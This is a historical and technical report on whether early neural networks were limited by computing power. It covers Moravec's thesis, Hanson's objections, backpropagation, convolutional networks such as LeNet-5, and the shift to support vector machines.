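# Were the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s held back by lack of computing power?

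## The claim that AI lacked computing power, and how neural networks can test it

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections until its outputs are right. Researchers enthusiastically took up these networks in the second half of the 1980s and used them for tasks such as reading handwritten digits. By the late 1990s, most of the field had moved on to other methods. A few groups returned to neural networks in the 2000s, using much faster machines, and in 2012 a network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's language models and image generators developed from that work.

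The basic method used in 2012 was more than twenty years old, so earlier neural networks may have stalled only because computers were too slow. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued that researchers across AI lacked computing power more than they lacked ideas. This report calls his claim the compute-bottleneck thesis.

### Moravec's thesis

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousand fold between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. His explanation was that computing became cheaper, but researchers also had less money to spend on each machine. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million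 machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

After 1990, spending per machine could hardly fall further, so AI researchers began to benefit from better hardware. By Moravec's count, an individual AI program had 30 MIPS of computing power by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years, machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country. Moravec wrote that ideas long dismissed as failures were suddenly starting to work.

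Character reading is the example closest to neural networks. According to Moravec, the best results at 1 MIPS came from programs finely crafted by hand. When common computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, good programs for reading printed and typewritten text appeared, but their designers had built the detectors for parts of letters themselves, and the programs learned very little. Trainable readers, which could learn an unusual typeface from examples, appeared as machines passed 100 MIPS, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything from data. Moravec reasoned that a larger program has more adjustable numbers than a programmer can sensibly set, so learning improves relative to hand design as computers become more powerful. A neural network consists almost entirely of adjustable numbers, so if he was right, neural networks should have benefited more than most programs from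 greater computing power.

All this is a correlation, and Moravec's own speech example shows how much besides computing power was changing. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognizer from Carnegie Mellon, used a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It also used hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers, which a faster computer would not have supplied.

Computer chess is better evidence for Moravec's claim because it provides a rough comparison group. Manufacturers lent chess programmers their biggest machines from 1960 onwards, and chess programs improved steadily while, according to Moravec, the rest of AI stood still. He credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. But chess has exact rules, and programmers knew how to turn extra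 speed into better play by looking further ahead. Other problems may not have benefited from speed in the same way.

The thesis still has supporters. Albanie (2025) endorsed it in *Reflections on 2025* under the name "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie had spent months on specialized designs for computer vision, and in early 2021 a simpler system with far more training outperformed them.

### Hanson's objections

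The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also published comments on it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998), an economist, asked whether progress in AI depends on the computer the median researcher uses or on the largest one available to anyone. If it depends on the median researcher's computer, a funder could speed up AI greatly by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the largest, Moravec should have given evidence of how powerful the largest available computers were between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

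Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that special-purpose machines (he had tried a Connection Machine himself) usually took so long to become usable that ordinary computers caught up. He calculated that pooling equipment by confiscating it from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would have given each of those sites a hundred times the power, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, pooling would still have been worthwhile, since a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

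Hanson's other objection concerned knowledge. Moravec had seen progress track hardware in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they believed the obstacle was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought, and that intuition needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether hardware speed determines how fast anyone acquires the terabytes.

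Moravec conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received computers capable of 100 trillion operations per second, other bottlenecks would emerge. But he maintained that under the conditions of 1998, computing power set the pace of progress.

Four days later Moravec sent a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would then succeed in year 20, because a millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings. If half of them were dismissed and the money went to hardware for the rest, the machines would be ready in year 19. With 125 researchers they would be ready in year 17, and with ten in year 14. Moravec did not believe the last figure. He thought that many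 contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," so ten people could not get through enough trial and error in the time.

That remark changes the thesis a good deal, because if progress needs many trials, computing power matters partly as a means of running them, and the number of people matters too. Hanson made a similar point when he said that the model lacked a production function, which neither man had. Such a function would give the number of successful trials that a given number of researchers with given machines would produce.

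### How a neural network learns

Each connection into a unit in a neural network has a weight. The unit multiplies each incoming number by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed curve to the total, x, to produce one output number. In the networks of the 1980s the curve was usually y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Units are arranged in layers, with an input layer that receives the data, one or more hidden layers in the middle, and an output layer that gives the answer.

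Hidden units let a network detect combinations of inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs, each on or off, and should switch on its output when exactly one of them is on. No weighting of the two inputs alone can do this. The output has to stay off when neither input is on, so each input needs a positive weight large enough to switch it on by itself. When both inputs are on, their weights add up to an even larger total, so the output comes on when it should stay off. *Learning Internal Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed a solution with a single hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on. It feeds the output through a weight of −2, which cancels the combined effect of the two inputs.

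Somebody could choose those weights by hand, but a large network needs a learning procedure to find them. The procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used half the squared difference between each output y and its desired value d, added up over all outputs and examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes all the gradients at once, and efficiently, by running the network forward to obtain the outputs, then working back from the output layer to the input using the chain rule of calculus.

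The smallest network that shows the whole procedure has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a row. In this example, the input and desired output are both 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 1.0.

- Forward: the hidden unit receives 0.5 and puts out 0.622. The output unit receives 0.622 and puts out 0.651. The loss is ½ × (0.651 − 1)² = 0.061.
- Back to the second weight: the output is off by −0.349. The slope of the curve at that point is y(1 − y) = 0.227, so the error signal at the output unit is −0.349 × 0.227 = −0.079. The gradient of a weight is the error signal at its far end times the number that came in, here −0.079 × 0.622 = −0.049.
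- Back to the first weight: the signal −0.079 passes back through the second weight (× 1.0) and the hidden unit's slope (× 0.235) and becomes −0.019. The input was 1, so the gradient is −0.019.
- Update: with a step size of 1, each weight moves by minus its gradient. The second weight rises from 1.0 to 1.049 and the first from 0.5 to 0.519.

When the network runs again with the corrected weights, its output rises from 0.651 to 0.659 and the loss falls from 0.061 to 0.058. Training repeats this process many times over many examples. The first weight got the smaller correction because its error signal had been multiplied by the curve's slope one more time, and the slope of this curve is never more than a quarter.

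Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in all those repetitions. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, as MIPS does for instructions of every kind. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, also distinguishes total compute from speed, since a slow machine can perform many operations if it runs for long enough.

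In one of the 1986 demonstrations, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. The network had two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers, and training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. Each example required about six operations per adjustable number (two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass), so the whole run was about ten million FLOP, which a 1-MIPS computer could finish in minutes. Training a network a thousand times larger on a thousand times as many examples would require a million times as many operations. The same computer would need about four months for that, even if it did one FLOP with every instruction.

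### Three readings of the thesis

"AI lacked computing power" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may count against another.

On the sufficiency reading, the methods of the period would have worked unchanged with enough compute. Hans Moravec leaned this way in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), where he wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but were impractical on existing machines. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) and doubted that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the power. For neural networks, the dispute can be tested by running an old method on new hardware with no other change. Results far better than the original ones would support the sufficiency reading,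 while a method that stalled until someone altered it or supplied more labelled data would count against it. What counts as "unchanged" is somewhat debatable. A bigger network surely qualifies, since more compute is what makes it possible, but a network with a different activation function does not.

The weaker, necessity reading holds that no method could have succeeded without much more compute, but leaves open what else was missing. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who also contributed to the 1998 commentary, took roughly this position when he called speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of intelligent machines the other. McCarthy rejected this reading as well. He thought that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. A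 later method that reached a modern result with only the computing power of an old machine would count against necessity. Support for necessity can only be provisional, because the claim also covers methods that nobody has found yet. The compute needed for a given result can fall as methods improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute needed to match the winning network of 2012 fell 44-fold in the following seven years.

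On the discovery reading, a lack of compute held AI back indirectly, because researchers needed more of it to find out which algorithms work. This reading too goes back to 1976, when Moravec wrote that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest improvements. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled imagining the growing computer as "a platform to evolve the algorithms." Hanson later came round to a similar view on his blog, Overcoming Bias. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* notes that algorithms and hardware have improved at roughly comparable rates in several fields, and suggests that better hardware lets people explore more ideas. In an addendum, Hanson raised another possibility, that people already knew of better algorithms that could not work on smaller machines. That explanation is much closer to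 the sufficiency reading, and the rates alone are not enough to distinguish it from discovery.

The history of particular inventions can distinguish between these readings. Evidence that the inventors of the later fixes needed many large experiments to find them would support the discovery reading. That reading would be weaker if they found the fixes by analysis or with small experiments that an older machine could have run, or if a fix had been in print for years and nobody had taken it up.

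Barnett offers a modern check, though on language models. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two recent model families and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible for a researcher with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and nine of the 36 needed a negligible amount. But some experiments that are small by modern standards would have been impractical on the machines Moravec was writing about, so these figures count less against the discovery reading than they seem to. One of the less demanding entries, a method for splitting text into pieces, took 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which would have kept a 500-MIPS computer of 1998 busy for more than five centuries. Barnett also counts only published experiments, which leaves out the failures that preceded them, but a researcher short of compute might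 have found a way to the same idea that used less of it.

A single experiment can count against some readings of the claim and not others. Suppose someone used today's methods to train a network on a 1990 workstation, and after a month it could do something nobody could do in 1990. That would refute the necessity reading for that task and make the sufficiency reading doubtful, since the change of method made the difference. The discovery reading could still be true, because finding the method might have taken twenty years of faster machines.

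### Why neural networks make a good test, and what weakens it

Most claims about what held a science back cannot be tested, because nobody can rerun the past. Neural networks come unusually close to an exception. Their central method, backpropagation with gradient descent, was the same in 1986 and 2012. The tasks have fixed scores, such as the percentage of digits misread. The old papers also describe their networks in enough detail to rebuild them, so researchers can vary the hardware and the method separately.

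Neural networks are also a useful test because Moravec did not pick them as a case he expected to support his thesis. In his 1998 commentary, he wrote that more specialized designs seemed "much superior for robots". But neural networks attract attention now because they succeeded, and a fair survey would include approaches that received plenty of compute and achieved little. Duch mentioned one, Japan's fifth-generation project, which advertised its machines by logical inferences per second and from which, in his words, "not much came out". Evidence for the thesis from neural networks would therefore support it for AI in general only to the extent that other methods resemble them.

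The more serious weakness is that computing power, labelled data and algorithms all improved over the same years. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that most of the algorithmic parts of deep learning had existed for decades and that unsuitable hardware largely caused the delay. She also argues that a breakthrough needs many things to go right together and fails if any one is missing. If so, removing the last obstacle looks like the cause of success, even though removing the earlier ones was also necessary. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

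The effects of the three inputs also can't simply be added together. Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, and the other was the transformer, which current systems use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At the training budgets of 2017, they estimated the gap at about 77 times. How much the better algorithm contributed therefore depends on the compute budget. A researcher with a small machine might have tried the transformer and seen little reason to prefer it.

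*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute. If computing power had stayed fixed, they might have found algorithms that made better use of small machines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be improvement in the quality of training data. These findings concern recent language models, and nobody has shown that the effects were as large for the networks of the 1990s. Still, they are a reason to doubt any single percentage for compute's share of progress. Experiments that change one input at a time are therefore better evidence here than any comparison of 1990 with 2012.

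### From 1986 to 2012

Engineers built special hardware for neural networks throughout the 1990s, but it never found a mass market. The hardware that eventually mattered was the graphics processor, which was developed for video games. It does many simple calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix arithmetic of a neural network. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), reports that graphics processors made training 50 or more times faster. Most of the dates below between 1989 and 2010 come from Hooker.

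| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish backpropagation in *Nature*. Others had found versions of it earlier. |
| 1989 | Yann LeCun and colleagues use backpropagation to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. |
| 1991 | Eduard Säckinger and colleagues build an analog neural-network chip, one of several promising designs that proved too costly to keep developing. |
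| 1998 | Moravec publishes his paper. Many researchers now prefer support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible margin. |
| 2004 | Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung run a neural network on a graphics processor. |
| 2006 | Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues train convolutional networks on graphics processors. |
| 2010 | Dan Cireşan and colleagues use graphics processors to train large networks on handwritten digits. |
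| 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton win the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. |

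## What neural networks could do on the machines of the time

Within a year of the 1986 papers on backpropagation, researchers were applying the method to real data. One network learned to pronounce English text. Others learned to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were paying for them. All these networks were very small, and several of the people who built them explained the reasons in writing.

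### NETtalk

English pronunciation is hard to reduce to simple rules. For example, "gave" and "brave" have a long *a*, but "have" does not. Commercial speech synthesizers of the 1980s used pronunciation rules and a long table of exceptions. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used examples to train a network called NETtalk to do the same job.

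NETtalk took a window of seven letters as input and was trained to produce the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs representing features of speech such as voicing, vowel height and stress. Counting an adjustable threshold for every unit, the network had 18,629 weights. A program compared the outputs with the code for each phoneme (a basic speech sound), picked the closest, and moved the window along by one letter.

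Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained the network on 1,024 words from a transcript of a young child talking. After 50 passes through them, it got 95% of the phonemes right. It got 78% on the child's next 439 words, which it had not been trained on. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 most common English words after training on them, and then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. These scores count phonemes, and the share of words pronounced entirely correctly would be lower. If the mistakes fell at random, a network scoring 77% would get only about one six-letter word in five entirely right. Five training passes through the dictionary raised the score to 90%, at which about half of six-letter words would be entirely right on the same assumption.

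Computing power did restrict Sejnowski and Rosenberg's work. They wrote that they were "limited by our computational resources to exploring small networks," and gave this as one reason for the seven-letter window. Their VAX 11/780, which ran at about 1 MIPS, trained a network of 10,000 weights at two letters per second. Fifty passes through the child's words come to roughly 230,000 letters, which would have taken the larger, full network two or three days.

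They tried some larger versions, and the gains were modest. Widening the window to eleven letters raised the score on the training words from 95% to 97.5%. A network with two hidden layers of 80 units, trained on the 1,000 common words, scored 80% on the dictionary instead of 77%. Training on more words seems to have helped more. In later, unpublished experiments, Sejnowski trained a network with an eleven-letter window on about 18,000 dictionary words, and it got 92% of the phonemes right in the 2,000 words he had held back. But each pass through 18,000 words takes 18 times as much arithmetic as a pass through 1,000, so using the extra data required a faster machine or more time.

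### The zip code network

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories took on a more practical task, recognizing handwritten digits from zip codes (postal codes). They had 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already found each zip code and cut it into single digits, and the team scaled each digit to a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained on 7,291 images and kept 2,007 for testing.

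Training took 23 passes through the training set and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network then misread 5.0% of the test digits but only 0.14% of the training digits, or about ten images, so further training on the same images had few errors left to correct. To do better on new digits, the team needed more examples or a design that generalized better from the ones it had.

### How convolution works

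The zip code network was a convolutional network. Each unit in the first hidden layer of such a network receives only a small patch of the image, rather than every pixel as in a plain network, and units that receive different patches use the same weights.

In a one-dimensional example, a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, moves along a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The network multiplies each of the first two pixels by its weight and adds the results, then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats. The outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the position of the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 1 also moves one place, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each position.

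The zip code network did this in two dimensions with filters of 5 by 5 pixels. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning network for character recognition*, the AT&T patent on the design by Denker, Howard, LeCun and colleagues, gives the details. Each unit applied the filter's 25 weights to its own patch of pixels but had its own threshold. The filter moved two pixels at a time, which produced an 8 by 8 grid of outputs called a feature map. The first hidden layer had twelve such maps, each with its own filter.

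Backpropagation needs only a small change to learn the filters. It calculates a gradient for every connection as if each had a separate weight, then adds up the gradients of all connections that share a weight. Each image therefore trains each filter at 64 positions.

The second hidden layer did the same with the first layer's maps, so its units could detect combinations of simple features. Two ordinary layers, in which every unit received input from the whole layer below, then used these combinations to choose among the ten digits. The table compares this design with a network that also has 1,000 units but no local patches or weight sharing.

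| Layer | Units | Weights if fully connected | Connections with local patches | Weights after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 768 | 197,376 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden | 192 | 147,648 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 351,124 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Local patches cut the number of connections from 351,124 to 64,660. The computer has to do a multiplication for every connection, so without the patches, three days of training would have become about sixteen, assuming the same number of passes. Sharing then cut the number of separate weights to 9,760. This did not reduce the arithmetic in each pass, because connections that share a weight still need a multiplication each, but it left far fewer weights to determine from the 7,291 training images. The network had 1.3 weights per training image,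 compared with 48 for the fully connected version.

Denker and colleagues claimed that the design reduced both the training data and the training time needed. But the Bell Labs team put more emphasis on data when they explained their choice. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) argued in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many weights to work well on new digits.

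Their next network supports the same conclusion. They modified the zip code design to have only 2,578 weights but 98,442 connections, and so accepted about 50% more arithmetic on each image in order to have about a quarter as many weights. The new network misread 3.4% of a test set that included 700 printed digits. All its mistakes were on handwriting, so it misread about 4.6% of the handwritten digits, against 5.0% before. The improvement is small, and the training set now included printed digits too, so it is hard to say how much the new design contributed. A faster computer would not have corrected about three quarters of the mistakes, since about half came from digits that the contractors had cut out badly and another quarter from wrong labels.

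Martin and Pittman, who trained networks on hand-printed digits from bank cheques at about the same time, got error rates of 4% to 5% and found that the size of the network made little difference. They thought a large training sample might be the most important factor. Their result conflicts with the Bell Labs argument about network design and the number of weights, but it also suggests that data mattered more than computing power.

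### LeNet-5 and the cheque reader

By the late 1990s the Bell Labs group had faster machines and many more digits to train on. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues described LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 60,000 weights and about 345,000 connections, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). They trained it on 60,000 images from MNIST, which they had assembled from the handwriting of Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Training took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor of a Silicon Graphics server. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of 10,000 test digits.

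The group then added 540,000 copies of the training images, shifted, stretched, squeezed or slanted at random, and the error fell to 0.8%. They showed the network as many images in total as before, each only about twice, so the gain came from more varied examples rather than longer training.

LeCun and colleagues also wrote that they had not even considered a network as complex as LeNet-5 in 1989, because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed. This is direct testimony that computing power held them back, though they cited the lack of data as well. They added that larger networks become feasible as computers improve, but need larger training sets.

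NETtalk took a few days to train, both of the zip code networks took three days, and LeNet-5 took two or three. Over these eleven years computers became much faster, and researchers used the speed to train bigger networks for about as long as before. This suggests that the size of the networks depended a good deal on the speed of the computers. But from 1989 to 1998 the number of training images also grew eightfold, slightly more than the number of weights, so the growth in data could explain the bigger networks just as well.

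LeNet-5 became the character reader in a system for reading bank cheques. Other parts of the system found the amount on the cheque, proposed several ways to cut it into characters, and ruled out readings that did not form a valid sum of money. The system could also reject a cheque and leave it to a human operator. According to LeCun and colleagues, banks considered a reader worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with fewer than 1% errors. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, theirs read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The group's previous system had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. They credited the improvement partly to a larger network with more training data, and partly to better use of the rules for how people write amounts.

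NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its products, and banks in the United States began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues wrote that it processed millions of cheques a day, although in their introduction they wrote millions a month. They did not give its share of all US cheques, but in a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton put that share at over 10% by the end of the 1990s.

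Neural networks also found uses outside vision. In 1992 HNC Software, a company in San Diego, introduced Falcon, which used a neural network to score payment-card transactions for signs of fraud. The task suited the methods of the time because a few numbers describe a transaction, and card issuers already had records of past transactions and knew which had been fraudulent. Around the same time, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned to play strong backgammon by playing against itself, so it needed no labelled examples.

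### Where the networks failed

The successes all had small inputs. LeNet-5 could recognize a digit rotated by up to about 30 degrees or drawn at up to twice the usual size, but each input was still a single character on a plain or speckled background. Objects in a photograph can face any direction, overlap one another and appear in any light. LeCun and colleagues conceded that fully invariant recognition of complex shapes was "still an elusive goal".

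By a rough calculation, training LeNet-5 on a large set of photographs would have taken years. A grey image of 200 by 200 pixels has 39 times as many pixels as the input to LeNet-5. A filter needs no more weights for a larger image, but the computer has to apply it at about 39 times as many positions. With the same filters and the same number of training images, training would have taken about three months instead of two or three days. The 2012 ImageNet contest set had twenty times as many images as MNIST, so training on it would have taken more than five years on the same processor. This is good evidence for the necessity reading, at least for methods like LeNet-5. But the calculation also assumes 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1998.

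Plain networks with many hidden layers were another disappointment. The MNIST comparisons by LeCun and colleagues show why researchers wanted them. A plain network with one hidden layer misread 4.7% of the digits with 300 hidden units and 4.5% with 1,000, so more than tripling the size hardly helped. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 units to the 300-unit network cut the error to 3.05%. But researchers who tried adding a third and a fourth layer to plain networks generally found that training became slow and unreliable and that the results were no better.

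The zip code network had three hidden layers and LeNet-5 had more, and both trained well, so depth alone was not the trouble. Convolution probably helped, and so did know-how that was missing from the basic method of 1986. Denker and colleagues drew each starting weight at random from a range that narrowed as the number of inputs to a unit increased. LeCun and colleagues wrote that training such a large network efficiently required several special techniques, and they devoted two appendices to the training procedure. This counts somewhat against the sufficiency reading, since even the best networks of the period did not use the 1986 method unchanged.

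The plain networks of 1998 may also not have reached their limit. When LeCun and colleagues straightened the slanted digits beforehand, the error of the 300-unit network fell from 4.7% to 1.6%, slightly lower than that of an early convolutional network on the unstraightened images. Most of the plain network's mistakes had therefore come from slant, which it had not learned to ignore. It might have learned to do so with more examples, or with much longer training on distorted copies.

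Long sequences caused a different difficulty. NETtalk had no memory and took in only seven letters at a time, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg acknowledged that this left out some information about stress and pronunciation from further away. A recurrent network can in principle use such information, because it feeds the outputs of its hidden units back in at the next step and so keeps a trace of earlier inputs. In 1994, however, Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reported that training recurrent networks by gradient descent became harder as the gap between a relevant input and the answer grew, even on simple artificial tasks with tiny networks.

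Lack of computing power is a poor explanation for that failure, since the tasks were small enough for the machines of the time. It is a much better explanation for the lack of progress on photographs, where the arithmetic alone would have taken years. But a network for photographs would also have needed far more labelled images and probably more layers, so a shortage of any of the three would explain the failure. Backpropagation did work in this period on problems with small inputs and thousands of labelled examples. These results can't establish which shortage stopped researchers from going further, because researchers never had enough computing power, labelled images or layers to test how far one would take them without the others.

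## Why researchers turned away in the late 1990s, and how they later explained it

By the late 1990s, few researchers were still trying to find out what larger neural networks could do. In 2003, three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They said the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. This doesn't prove prejudice, since the neural-network papers of 2000 may have been weaker, but it does confirm that interest had moved elsewhere.

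### Support vector machines

Vladimir Vapnik and several colleagues developed the support vector machine, or SVM, at Bell Labs, in the same group as LeCun. An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on each side. A straight boundary often can't separate the classes, so the SVM first adds features to each example according to a fixed formula. Suppose three examples lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the others. No single cut-off can separate it from both neighbours. With the square of the position as a second feature, the examples become the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes with half a unit to spare on each side. For images, the added features may be products of several pixels, and there can be billions of them. The SVM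 doesn't have to calculate them individually, because it uses only a measure of how similar two examples are. In the example above, the similarity of positions a and b is ab + a²b².

An SVM learns only how much weight to give its features, while a neural network also learns the features themselves. The SVM's weighting problem has a single best solution, so training the same SVM again on the same data gives the same result. A neural network's result can vary with the random starting weights, the step size and when training stops. In a 2012 online lecture, Hinton granted that SVMs had needed less expertise, given repeatable results and come with a much better theory. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, traced that theory to the late 1960s and wrote that it had produced practical algorithms only in the mid-1990s.

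SVMs were also accurate. Simard and colleagues listed MNIST errors of 1.4% for an ordinary SVM, 0.8% for LeNet-5 and 0.6% for a "virtual" SVM, which also learned from altered copies of its most informative training images. The ordinary SVM's result is more striking than the virtual SVM's because the ordinary SVM had no built-in knowledge of images. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would ruin a convolutional network but would not affect this SVM. The plain network with 1,000 hidden units in the 1998 comparison had no such knowledge either, and its error was 4.5%. Anyone whose data were not images would have been choosing between a plain network and an SVM, and the SVM was easier to use and apparently much better.

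### The statistical case against large networks

Statisticians had also given a reason to expect that large networks would fail. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, considered what would happen if someone trained the same method many times, each time on a different random set of examples. For any given input, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

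expected squared error = (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions

Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true value. Suppose the true value is 10, and a rigid method trained on three different sets of examples predicts 7, 8 and 9. Its average is 8, so its squared bias is 4. Its variance is 0.67, which brings its average squared error to 4.67. A flexible method predicts 6, 10 and 14. Its average is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance of 10.67 gives it a larger error than the rigid method.

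A network with few hidden units resembles the rigid method, because there are many patterns it cannot represent. Adding hidden units lowers the bias but tends to raise the variance, since the network can then fit accidents of its particular training set. Geman and colleagues thought this could be remedied by a larger training set or by assumptions built into the network's design. They acknowledged that a network could in theory learn any task if it grew slowly enough as examples accumulated. They thought this was realistic for judging loan applications, where about 20 numbers describe each applicant and lenders have very large files of past cases. But for difficult problems in vision and speech, they expected the necessary training sets to be prohibitively large.

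Geman and colleagues also flatly denied that computing power was the bottleneck, six years before Moravec's paper. They wrote that "parallel architectures and fast hardware do not help here." Jackel, the head of LeCun's group at Bell Labs, was the editor who communicated their paper to the journal. He may not have seen it as an attack on his group's work, because convolution is the kind of designed-in assumption that Geman and colleagues thought necessary, and the Bell Labs team had defended it with a similar argument about the number of weights.

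The argument overestimated the danger of large networks. Geman and colleagues noted that stopping training early might limit the variance, and that their results on handwritten digits were less clear-cut than those on artificial data. In later experiments on a noisy sine curve, an older statistical method, polynomial fitting, badly overfitted the noise when given too many terms, but a network with 50 hidden units did hardly worse than one with 10. AlexNet eventually had about 60 million weights, or 50 per training image, almost the same ratio as in the fully connected zip code network that the Bell Labs team had ruled out in 1989. AlexNet also used deformed training images and dropout to limit overfitting, so the old worry had some basis. In the 1990s, anyone who judged the risk of overfitting by the number of weights had a respectable reason not to try large networks, even on a fast machine.

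### Two bets and a company break-up

In his 2012 lecture, Hinton described two bets that Jackel and Vapnik made in 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with definite conditions and bounds, of why big networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would still win if he found the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind. Jackel and Vapnik also published a comparison of methods for reading digits in 1995, with LeCun and others (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, *Learning Algorithms For Classification*).

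Hinton concluded that both men were wrong, Jackel about the theory and Vapnik about the networks. As he describes the bets, neither concerned computing power. This suggests that people at the centre of the dispute saw it as a matter of theory, but the evidence is weak because people bet on what they disagree about, and Jackel and Vapnik may have agreed about computers. LeCun and colleagues did consider hardware, writing in 1998 that faster machines would make larger networks feasible.

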